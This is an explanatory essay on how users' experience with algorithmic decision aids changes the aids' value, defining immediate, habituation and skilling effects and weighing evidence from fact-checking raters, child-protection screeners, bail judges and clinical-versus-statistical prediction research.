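# Human learning from experience and the long-run value of algorithmic decision support

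## How experience can change the value of a decision aid

A decision support tool is software that gives a person a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of evidence and leaves the final decision to them. Judges setting bail use tools that score how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another offence. Radiologists use them to find abnormalities on scans, and child-protection staff use them to decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Companies that build AI systems have begun to give such tools to human reviewers, the people who check, rate or approve an AI system's output or actions.

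All of these people also learn from the cases they handle, so a tool that helps a newcomer a lot may add little for the same person a year later, or it may add more. An organisation needs to know which before it decides whether to keep the tool, and before a software failure leaves its staff to work without it.

Suppose a caseworker at a child-protection hotline sees a risk score with every call. On her first day, the score may be the best information she has. After a thousand calls, she may recognise most of the patterns behind it, so it rarely changes her mind. Or she may have learned that the score tends to be too high for one type of household, which lets her use it better than a newcomer could. Or she may have stopped opening the case file whenever the score is low. Each of these changes what the tool adds, and her agency could not tell from its yearly accuracy figures which had happened.

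Most trials of a decision aid do not test whether its value changes as users gain experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt in any way with users adapting as they gain experience with the tool.

### Task skill, tool skill and checking effort

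The caseworker's three possible histories involve three separate things. Task skill is how well she judges a case without a tool. Tool skill is how well she decides which of the tool's recommendations to trust and what to make of the rest. Checking effort is how much work she puts into a case before signing it off.

Task skill can rise quickly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Raters working alone got 75.1% right in an early wave and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool was more practised. In the later wave, the form of AI help that had worked best before no longer produced a measurable gain. However, some raters had already worked with the AI assistant, some had worked only without it, and some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The later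 wave therefore doesn't cleanly compare either first-time or long-time users of the assistant with people who never had help.

Tool skill is harder to observe because the obvious measure, how often people follow the tool, can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents followed the suggestions more over time, and those who followed them most closely gained the most. But the best agents also followed them more over time, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

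In Kentucky, by contrast, a 2011 law made a risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision, and its effect faded. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed how judges set bail, but that the changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that the rate of release without bail money rose by 13 percentage points early on, and that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in felony sentencing also appeared to use the scores less over time. The judges may have learned where the scores were weak, or they may have just stopped reading them. Release rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not measure whether the judges' decisions were correct.

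The effort people put into checking is also a behaviour. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents to public software projects. Reviewers gave approval in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their written comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their experience to the last. They seem to have put less effort into checking. But the study did not measure the quality of the code, and a reviewer who checks less because the code has improved may be making no more mistakes than before.

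### The four effects

Measuring a tool's value to an experienced person requires comparing outcomes at the same point in that person's career. Statisticians do this with potential outcomes, the results that the same person would get on the same case under different histories. Only one of these histories happens, but a trial that assigns histories at random can estimate the average result under each.

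Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, worked out a version of this for repeated treatments. One of their examples is a monthly report on household energy use. Households cut their consumption after the first report, but the effect shrank sharply after only a few more. Another is "ads blindness", in which web users who keep seeing poor advertisements stop noticing them. Basse and colleagues separated the effect of receiving the treatment now from the effect of having received it before. Wang and Baiocchi applied this distinction to people who make decisions with an algorithm's help, and added a measure of what happens when the help is removed.

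Their definitions require four potential outcomes, all measured at the same moment. Y(past, now) is the average outcome, where each entry is 1 if people have the tool in that period and 0 if they do not. For example, Y(0,1) is the average outcome for experienced people who have always worked without the tool and get it today.

| Effect | What it compares | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | First use of the tool, against never having had it | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) |
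| Habituation effect | Use after long exposure, against first use | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) |
| Global effect | Always having had the tool, against never having had it | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) |
| Skilling effect | Losing the tool after long use, against never having had it | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) |

The habituation and skilling effects can each be positive or negative. Wang and Baiocchi call a negative skilling effect deskilling and a positive one upskilling.

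An identity follows at once. Start from the global effect, Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), then subtract Y(0,1) and add it back:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

**global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect**

Wang and Baiocchi state this themselves. A further quantity, the withdrawal loss, is not among their four effects; the name and the derivation are additions, obtained by simple arithmetic from their definitions. It is the drop in performance when people who are used to the tool lose it, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). Subtracting Y(0,0) from both terms gives:

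Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

**withdrawal loss = global effect − skilling effect**

These definitions assume that one person's use of the tool does not affect a colleague's decisions, that the tool affects the patient or defendant only through the decision, and that the algorithm stays the same throughout. If the vendor replaces the software halfway through the year, long-time users will have formed their habits on the old version, which makes the habituation effect hard to interpret. Wang and Baiocchi note that large language models often violate the last assumption, but they expect the same ideas to apply.

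### What the signs can and cannot show

If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people do worse when they first get the tool and recover as they learn to use it. Wang and Baiocchi call this a burn-in period, and suggest realistic practice before using the tool on live cases, or an interface that is easier to learn.

The opposite pattern, a good start followed by decline, has at least two explanations. Users may come to over-rely on the tool, following it when it is wrong in cases they would have judged correctly alone. Or they may grow tired of it and ignore it even when it is right. Both produce a negative habituation effect, but they call for opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which has happened.

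A positive habituation effect is also ambiguous. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simplified models, each exposure makes the user more likely to agree with the algorithm, whether or not it is right. Suppose the decisions are yes or no and the algorithm is right 90% of the time. A user who agrees with it in 70% of cases, independently of whether it is right, decides correctly in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them. If long use raises agreement to 80%, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The habituation effect is +8 points, even though the only change is that the user agrees with the algorithm more often.

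In another of their models, the user learns to agree more when the algorithm is right and less when it is wrong. This also produces a positive habituation effect, but here the user has gained tool skill. Telling the two users apart requires looking at the cases the algorithm got wrong, where the user who merely gives in drops from 30% correct to 20% and the user who has learned improves.

Reduced scrutiny and the habituation effect need separate names because a reviewer can check less and get better results, at least while the tool is good and the reviewer's disagreements with it are close to random. An expert who disagrees with the tool for good reasons has more to lose by deferring to it.

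### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a large group of caseworkers have each handled a thousand cases. Before a test, half have had the tool from the start and half have never had it. During the test, some people in each half have the tool and some do not.

| | Without the tool today | With the tool today |
|---|---|---|
| Never had it before | 80% correct | 81% correct |
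| Had it all along | 78% correct | 84% correct |

The immediate effect is 81 − 80 = +1, so a practised person who uses the tool for the first time gains almost nothing. The habituation effect is 84 − 81 = +3, so the tool helps people more when they know it well. These two effects add up to the global effect, 84 − 80 = +4. The skilling effect is 78 − 80 = −2, because long-time users without the tool do worse than colleagues who never had it. The withdrawal loss is 84 − 78 = 6, which equals the global effect minus the skilling effect, 4 − (−2).

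Suppose that as newcomers these caseworkers got 70% right alone and 78% with the tool. They had no habits yet, so the immediate effect and the global effect were both +8 points. After a thousand cases, the global effect is +4. Wang and Baiocchi show that any such change is the sum of the change in the immediate effect and the habituation effect. The immediate effect fell by 7 points, from 8 to 1, and habituation added 3. The tool lost value because people learned to do the job without it, though familiarity with the tool offset part of the loss.

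An agency that gave the tool to everybody would see accuracy rise from 78% to 84%, and a manager could easily credit the software. The agency would not see that people without the tool would have improved from 70% to 80% over the same period, reducing the tool's advantage from 8 percentage points to 4.

The immediate effect of a decision aid might change as its users gain practice, as the mix of cases changes, or when a shortage of places forces decisions that nobody would otherwise make. Basse and colleagues advise checking that the effect of a single exposure is stable over time before projecting it into the future. That stability is in doubt for professionals who are still learning their job.

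### Why a large withdrawal loss can mislead

The withdrawal loss is the easiest of these quantities to observe by accident, because when software breaks down or a contract lapses, everyone can see what happens to the work. In the example, the tool was worth four points of accuracy, but the agency might well conclude that it was worth six, because accuracy would drop from 84% to 78% without it. The other two points are the difference between how accurately the staff now work alone and how accurately they would have worked had they never used the tool. This difference is not enough to tell whether they forgot something they once knew or never learned it, because it does not compare them with their own past.

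More invented cases make the point clearer. In each row of this table, people who never had the tool get 80% right.

| | Long-time users, with the tool | Long-time users, after losing it | Global effect | Skilling effect | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 84% | 78% | +4 | −2 | 6 |
| Pure dependence | 80% | 74% | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Lasting learning | 84% | 84% | +4 | +4 | 0 |
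| Ignored tool | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dependent users lose six points without the tool, just as the caseworkers in the example do, but they do no better with it than if they had never had it, because they have replaced their own skill with the software's. In the row below, the tool appears worthless when it fails because performance doesn't drop, but its users have learned what they could from it and keep a four-point gain. The last row also shows no loss, here because nobody was paying attention to the tool. A withdrawal loss means little unless we know how people who never had the tool perform.

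The customer-support agents come close to the case of lasting learning. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, report that when the AI assistant went down without warning, agents used to it still outperformed those who had never had it. In the terms used here, that is a positive skilling effect. *Generative AI at Work* also compares the agents' performance during outages with their own performance before the assistant arrived and finds a gain, but this is weaker evidence because they had more months on the job by then. Both comparisons measure productivity, chiefly the number of customer problems solved per hour, so the result may not carry over to a judge or a doctor whose main concern is accuracy. There is also evidence of deskilling, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the best-known field study, of doctors performing colonoscopies, as contested.

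Combining the two identities also helps check whether past use of a tool has changed its users. The withdrawal loss minus the immediate effect equals the habituation effect minus the skilling effect. If past use has changed nothing, the habituation and skilling effects are both zero, and a veteran loses as much by giving up the tool as an equally practised colleague would gain by adopting it. In the example, the veteran loses six points and the colleague gains one, so past use has had an effect.

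### Three views of the long run

One view is that practice makes assistance unnecessary, because people learn from their own cases most of what they would get from the tool. If so, the tool's immediate effect should be large for newcomers and shrink towards zero, or become negative, as people gain experience without it. Veterans should then lose little when the tool is removed.

Others hold that experience teaches too little to replace a statistical prediction, however many cases a person has seen. If they are right, the tool's immediate effect should stay clearly positive after a thousand cases, and a veteran who loses the tool should lose about as much performance as an experienced person new to the tool would gain from it. Both views are compatible with habituation and skilling effects of zero.

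The remaining view is that the tool itself changes what its user learns, for better or worse. It predicts that habituation and skilling effects are too large to ignore, but not whether they are positive or negative. If so, a trial of first-time users would miss part of the tool's long-run value, and an outage among experienced users would also give the wrong figure. In the example, the trial gives one point and the outage gives six, while the true figure is four.

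## The view that practice makes assistance unnecessary

A risk score for a hotline call summarises records that the caseworker can read herself, so once she recognises the same patterns, the score mostly matches her own judgment. The same is true of any tool that uses information its user also sees. Such a tool can change a decision only when its output differs from the user's judgment, and practice changes which of the two is more likely to be right.

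A little arithmetic shows where this leads. Take a yes-or-no decision that a person alone gets right in a share h of cases and the tool gets right in a share a. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the person gives way to the tool in a fixed share s of the disagreements, with no idea which ones deserve it. Cases that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison, and the tool changes the person's accuracy by

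**s × (a − h)**

In a hypothetical case, a tool is right 85% of the time and a newcomer 70%, and she defers to the tool in 40% of their disagreements. The tool raises her accuracy by 0.4 × 15 = 6 percentage points. Once practice has brought her own accuracy to 85%, the tool adds nothing. If she reaches 90% and still defers as often, it lowers her accuracy by 2 points, even though the tool is as accurate as before.

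She can avoid this if she has enough tool skill to defer to the tool mainly when it is right. But as her own judgment improves, she makes fewer mistakes for the tool to correct and has more correct answers that it could lead her to abandon. She therefore has to become more and more selective to keep the tool worth using. Reading the advice also takes time, even when it doesn't change her answer.

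### The fact-checking study

The clearest evidence for this view comes from a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which ran in three waves. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the study counted their majority verdict as correct. It measured the accuracy of raters recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. These raters had only a short tutorial and checked the sentences by searching the web.

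The researchers also trained an AI system to do the same job, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. The AI got 87.7% of the sentences right, while 475 people working alone in the first wave averaged 75.1%.

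The AI did much worse where its own runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, it got 60.5% right, while a majority vote of the human raters got 71.3%. Confidence-based routing accepts the AI's answer where its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. Routing those 280 sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is small because people's 10.8-point advantage applies to only 15% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, and a threshold fixed in advance might do slightly worse.

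The second wave tested whether AI help would further improve people's accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. This was a demanding test because the AI was less accurate than the raters on those sentences. One group of raters worked alone, and nine others each saw a different version of the AI's output, with about 70 people in each group. The unaided raters got 67.3% right. Those who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, got 73.3%. No other version produced a statistically significant gain. Raters who saw a "debate" between two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts got 64.9%, slightly worse than the unaided raters.

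Splitting the hard sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right helps explain the difference:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Jain and colleagues give all these figures except the 45%, which follows from the other two in its row. The AI's verdict persuaded raters whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, its verdict removed about half of the mistakes that unaided raters made, but when it was wrong, raters lost about a quarter of their correct answers. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. The quotations alone were less persuasive, but they did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, perhaps because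 a good quotation is still useful to a rater who interprets it differently from the AI.

In the third wave, about 470 people took part in each of four groups, which between them covered all 1,918 sentences.

| | First or second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, all sentences | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Unaided, 280 hard sentences | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| With the AI's quotations, hard sentences | 73.3% | No detectable difference from unaided |
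| With the AI's full output and confidence, hard sentences | No detectable difference from unaided | 70.0% |
| Routing to unaided raters, all sentences | 89.3% | 90.3% |

On the hard sentences, unaided raters now did slightly better than raters who saw the AI's quotations had done in the second wave. The quotations no longer helped, and the full output made raters about four points worse.

The second-wave figures allow a rough check on whether better raters would be enough to produce this pattern. Suppose raters' accuracy without help had risen by the same 6.8 points whether the AI was right or wrong, and they had kept deferring to its verdict at the same rates as before. The version with reasoning and verdict, which had raised accuracy by 2.5 points, would then have lowered it by about half a point. This estimate is calculated from the published figures, and Jain and colleagues do not report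 it. It suggests that better raters alone could have eliminated the benefit of seeing the verdict, but it doesn't fully account for the four-point loss, which came from a version that also displayed the AI's confidence.

The formula also shows where help should remain useful. Across all the sentences, the AI's 87.7% was still five points above the practised raters' 82.7%, but on the hard ones it was almost 14 points below them. Jain and colleagues report that when people rated every sentence, those with AI help did better than those without it but did not beat the AI alone. So help became unnecessary on the sentences where the AI had been weak from the start. On the others, an organisation would do better to accept the AI's answer than to show it to a person, which is what routing does. With practised raters, routing was still 2.6 points better than the AI alone, and showing those raters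 the quotations added only another 0.2 points.

The study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from routing the hard sentences to people who saw the quotations. That was two points higher than routing them to unaided people in the first wave. But Jain and colleagues collected the ratings made with quotations after the second wave, and they let all earlier participants return. Individual raters with the quotations got 75.1% of the hard sentences right, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters in the third wave. Most of the two-point advantage could be due to raters having more practice, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

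### How much of the improvement was practice

The third wave was open to the whole pool, so it did not follow a fixed group of people as they learned. The people who come back to a task may be those who were good at it or liked it enough to take care. Jain and colleagues do not separate this selection from the effect of practice.

Raters may also have worked harder. They got through 25.2 sentences an hour in the first wave and only 13.0 in the third. AI help explains part of the slowdown, since three of the four groups in the third wave had it, and every form of help had made people slower in the second wave. But if the unaided raters also slowed down, some of their extra accuracy came from putting more effort into checking and would disappear if they began to hurry.

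In a side experiment, Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the hard sentences, unaided accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference well within chance. But on the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. With the bonus, the advantage from the quotations fell from 6 points to 3.5 and was no longer statistically significant. The groups were small, and the people who had both the bonus and AI help did their work a week later than the others. Still, an organisation that pays for careful work may get part of the tool's benefit before anyone has had time to learn.

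The second-wave benefit may also have been partly luck. Raters did better with the quotations than alone (p = 0.023), and a difference this large would turn up about 2% of the time if the quotations had no effect. That would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with working alone. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test would still be about one in three. The largest of several measured benefits tends to be smaller when measured again, whether or not the raters have improved.

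The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Individual raters' accuracy rose by 7.6 points between the first wave and the third. Majority-vote accuracy was 85.8% in the third wave, but Jain and colleagues give two figures for the first, 80.6% and 84.7%. If the higher one is right, voting groups improved by only 1.1 points. This could happen if practice mainly reduced occasional slips, because a majority vote already removes most of those. The number of votes per sentence also differed between the waves, so the individual figures are safer to compare.

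Even a real improvement in skill could have more than one source. Because the third wave mixed people who had used the assistant before with people who had not, the difference between raters with and without help is a blend of the immediate effect and the withdrawal loss:

**measured difference = (1 − p) × immediate effect + p × withdrawal loss**

Jain and colleagues do not report p, the share of raters who had used the assistant before. The practice view predicts a result near zero, but this could also arise if most of the raters had used the assistant and learned from it how to search for good evidence. They would then lose nothing when it was removed, but the assistant would still have been worth having. Raters needed some source of learning, and the only feedback Jain and colleagues describe is on the tutorial quiz.

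### A fading effect in child protection

Prolific raters work for an hour or two at a time, and nobody's safety depends on their decisions. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied child-protection staff in a large county in the western United States, whose job includes deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to follow up. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour and review up to four reports. From December 2021, the supervisor could look up a score from 1 to 20 for how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. Because of a limitation in the agency's software, only morning teams, not afternoon teams, could see the score.

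Morning teams with the score followed up fewer of the low-risk reports. When they did follow one up, they were more likely to choose an informal family assessment over a formal investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan found no such change for higher-risk reports. They say the effects were small, appeared mainly in the first months and then faded.

The evidence for this fade is thin. Haim and Vaithianathan do not report results separately for each period. They started with about 130,000 records, each for one child named in one report, but their main regressions use 6,845 of them and the supplementary ones about 22,800. They could not reliably tell morning meetings from afternoon ones before the score arrived, so they could not check whether the two were already diverging. After it arrived, morning teams followed up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. This gap is in the opposite direction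 to their estimated effect of the score, so their finding depends heavily on statistical adjustments.

If the effect did fade, they suggest that the staff had either absorbed the score's predictions or stopped paying attention to them. Even the first possibility fits the practice view badly, because these teams were screening reports long before the score existed. If ordinary casework had taught them what the score contained, its introduction should have changed very little, yet its effect was largest then. Anything they learned afterwards is more likely to have come from the score itself. They also had few chances to learn, since staff screen reports several times a month alongside their main work.

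Staff who learned something from the score in morning meetings would presumably still know it in afternoon meetings. Staff sign up for meetings as their schedules allow, and the teams keep changing, so the same person could easily attend a morning meeting one week and an afternoon meeting the next. Haim and Vaithianathan do not report how many people did both. If many did, and they had learned something useful, afternoon decisions would have improved too, and the difference between the sessions would have shrunk just as the agency was benefiting most from the score.

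Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that this happened, because staff saw the score too rarely to work out its logic in the time available. They may well be right, but the same argument counts against their suggestion that staff had absorbed the score's predictions, since that would also require learning a good deal from a small number of scores.

That leaves disregard of the score as the more likely explanation. There is some evidence against this too, because staff looked up the score more often as time went on. They may have opened the dashboard because managers encouraged them to, and then decided as they would have anyway. Haim and Vaithianathan also mention that the score may have become less accurate after the pandemic changed who reported families to the hotline. Separate monthly figures for the two sessions would help to distinguish disregard from learning, because morning decisions should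 have drifted back towards the afternoon pattern if staff were ignoring the score, whereas afternoon decisions should have drifted towards the morning one if staff were carrying over what they had learned.

Staff can also disregard a score from the beginning. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, made soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The transcripts cover 207 reports, and teams could see the score for some of them. Staff were interested in very high and very low scores but mostly ignored those in between. When a score conflicted with their view, they tended to explain it away, saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or had no information about its present situation. Eiermann and colleagues found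 only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

These workers weren't hostile to the tool, and their complaint about it was accurate, because such scores are based on past records and leave out the allegation under discussion. Experience could give people good reasons to override a score. But a team that had learned nothing could offer the same reasons, and readers of a transcript can't tell whether overriding the score improved the decision.

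### Experienced screeners and their own judgment

For practice to make assistance unnecessary, people's own judgment must become good enough to replace the tool; it isn't enough that they stop following it. Haim and Vaithianathan compared the score with staff's actual decisions and found that the score was much better at predicting which children would be removed from home within two years. This counts against the idea that screeners learn the same patterns from their cases. But the comparison favours the score, because its developers built it to predict removals, while screeners have to decide whether the current allegation meets a legal standard. A serious allegation against a family with no history can easily meet that standard.

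*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compares experienced and newer staff more directly. It studies call screeners at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who have had a risk score since August 2016. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the score was introduced and another 300 after it, while the 16 junior screeners had started later. The two groups saw reports with similar scores, but the seniors recommended investigation more often at every level of risk. The difference remained after adjusting for the type of allegation, the children's ages and other features of the case. The juniors' decisions also followed the score more closely.

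This fits the practice view, since people who learned the job without a score have their own judgment to rely on. But the study measures only how far screeners agree with the score. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good record of which children were later harmed, and they say they cannot tell whose decisions were better. The seniors may have noticed dangers that the score missed, or they may have kept to a more cautious standard from earlier years. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave experienced staff the more complicated cases, which could explain part of the gap.

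A software fault provides a better test. Until February 2019, the system miscalculated some of the information behind the scores, so the scores screeners saw were often too low. Nobody told them about the fault, but they could look up the correct records in the county's databases. As a group, they partly made up for it, recommending investigation more often when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior screeners did this better than juniors, as they should have if years of experience gave them an independent grasp of risk.

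The study had so few screeners that it could have missed a modest difference, and every junior had handled at least 300 reports by the end. Perhaps 300 reports are enough to learn when a score looks wrong for a particular family, and the seniors' additional years added little. Practice would then matter a great deal early in a career and much less afterwards. The Prolific raters, who improved over fairly few sessions, would fit the same pattern.

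### A trial in which professionals still gained

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the practice view comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report on the trial, which they ran for 17 months from November 2020 and which covered 4,681 children. Each time a new household came up, a computer decided at random whether the screening team could see a risk score for its children, and the household kept the same status if it was reported again. About 170 staff took part, in teams of around five. They didn't have to look at the score, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

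Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, which combines six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Teams that could see the score more often investigated children who later turned out to be at risk of harm, without investigating more families overall.

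The staff were working professionals who could already look up nearly everything that went into the score. If experience had taught them to use those records as well as the software could, the score should have made no difference to how many children ended up in hospital.

However, the same staff handled families with and without a score, so the trial has a version of the problem with the morning and afternoon sessions. At the start, everyone was new to the score, and the difference between the two groups of families was the immediate effect. A few months later, staff had grown used to having a score, so the difference was closer to the withdrawal loss. The trial understates the score's value if staff had learned something from it that they applied to every family, and overstates it if they had come to depend on it and judged less well without it.

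The overall figures are also averages over 17 months, so they cannot show whether the benefit was shrinking. The fall in the harm index was slightly larger, at 0.06 standard deviations, among children first reported in the first year. Grimon and Mills attribute this to having been able to follow those children for longer. A benefit that faded as staff gained experience would produce the same pattern, but the difference is so small that it may be due to chance.

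Grimon and Mills's account of how the score helped is also relevant to the argument about cues. They found from the notes teams wrote during their discussions that the score changed what people talked about. Teams that had it seemed to pay more attention to who lived in the household and what had changed there recently, neither of which they could learn from the score. The gains were largest for complicated reports and for those where staff had said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation. The teams did not simply follow the score, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

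This resembles the result for quotations in the fact-checking study, where people gained most from material that saved them some searching and left the conclusion to them. It also exposes a gap in the argument that practice makes assistance unnecessary. The formula compares a person's accuracy with a tool's and takes the person's accuracy as given. But a screener's accuracy depends on how much she can read before deciding, and these teams had only minutes for each family. A screener who could work out the score herself, given an hour with the records, may still make better decisions if she doesn't have to.

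## The view that experts keep needing statistical predictions

An expert might keep needing a score even without time pressure. Some psychologists have long argued that experts with the whole file and plenty of time still predict less accurately than a simple formula, and that more years on the job do not eliminate the difference.

Grove and Meehl's claim in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* is about how people combine information once they have it. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical or statistical method, an equation or table turns the facts into a prediction. Those facts can include an interviewer's ratings, so a clinician who notices useful things about a patient may still be poor at combining them.

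### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those made by a statistical formula. The predictions were about such things as who would do well in training, who would offend again and who would recover from a mental illness. In nearly all of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts. Meehl returned to the question with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). By then there were close to 100 comparisons, and almost all of them had the same result.

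Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg gave 29 psychologists and trainees 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire and asked them to tell neurosis from psychosis. A formula that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. The psychologists averaged 62%, and the best of them got 67%. In a follow-up, people practised on further patients with the correct diagnosis on the back of each sheet. After thousands of practice judgments, none of them had reached 70%.

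In another study they describe, Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to detect progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests, and gave some of them a formula's answer as well. The formula alone got 83% right. Without it, inexperienced clinicians got 63% right and experienced ones 58%. With it, they got 68% and 75%, so both groups would have done better by copying the formula. The immediate gain was 5 points for the inexperienced group and 17 for the experienced one, the reverse of what the practice view predicts. This is a single study of one diagnosis, so the size of the difference shouldn't carry much weight.

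The broadest count comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues. It pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Statistical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were about equally accurate in roughly half the studies. The statistical advantage did not depend on how much experience the clinicians had.

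The formula usually ties with the clinician or does modestly better. Most of these studies compare a person with a formula, which shows how much a tool could help (the a − h in the earlier calculation) but not how much of that help people use. The studies are still evidence against the idea that a long career is enough to make a clinician as accurate as a formula.

### Judgement noise

Dawes, Faust and Meehl attribute much of the formula's advantage to consistency. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. A clinician may give a previous illness a lot of weight on Monday and little on Friday, because she is tired, has just seen a striking case, or read the file in a different order. This variation, which has nothing to do with the case itself, is called judgement noise.

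Researchers can fit a formula to an expert's own past decisions, and the formula can then predict even better than the expert. This is because it reproduces the way she usually weighs the cues, without her day-to-day variation.

Suppose a clinician makes yes-or-no predictions, and her usual way of weighing the cues would be right in 80% of cases if she always followed it. In 15% of cases, for no good reason, she goes against it. In those cases she is right only when her usual method would have been wrong, so her overall accuracy is 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% = 71%. A formula that always applies her usual method would be right in 80% of cases, using only information she already has.

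Suppose that after some years of practice her usual method improves to 85% accuracy, and she departs from it in only 10% of cases. Her overall accuracy is now 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 15% = 78%. This is seven percentage points higher than before, but still lower than the accuracy of a formula modelled on her earlier judgments.

Not every departure is noise, of course. She may go against her usual method because she has noticed something that the formula leaves out. If she departs from it in a share r of cases, and her departures are right in a share q of those, they change her accuracy by

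**r × (2q − 1)**

In the first example, q is 20%, so her departures from the formula lower her accuracy by 0.15 × 0.6 = 9 percentage points. If they were right 60% of the time, they would raise it by 3 points. Departures raise accuracy only if they are right more than half the time, and much of the dispute about experts is over whether their departures are right that often.

### Judges and the model

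Bail decisions offer a large-scale test of this view. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied cases heard in New York City from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from information the judge had at the hearing, such as the current charge and the criminal record, but left out race, ethnicity and gender.

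Comparing the model with the judges is hard because nobody, including the judge, finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants.

To illustrate the method, suppose Judge A releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. Judge B releases 80, and 15 miss court. The model ranks A's 90 released defendants by risk and selects the riskiest ten for detention. Six of those ten missed court, so detaining them would leave 80 people released and 12 missed court dates, compared with B's 15. The calculation uses only observed outcomes.

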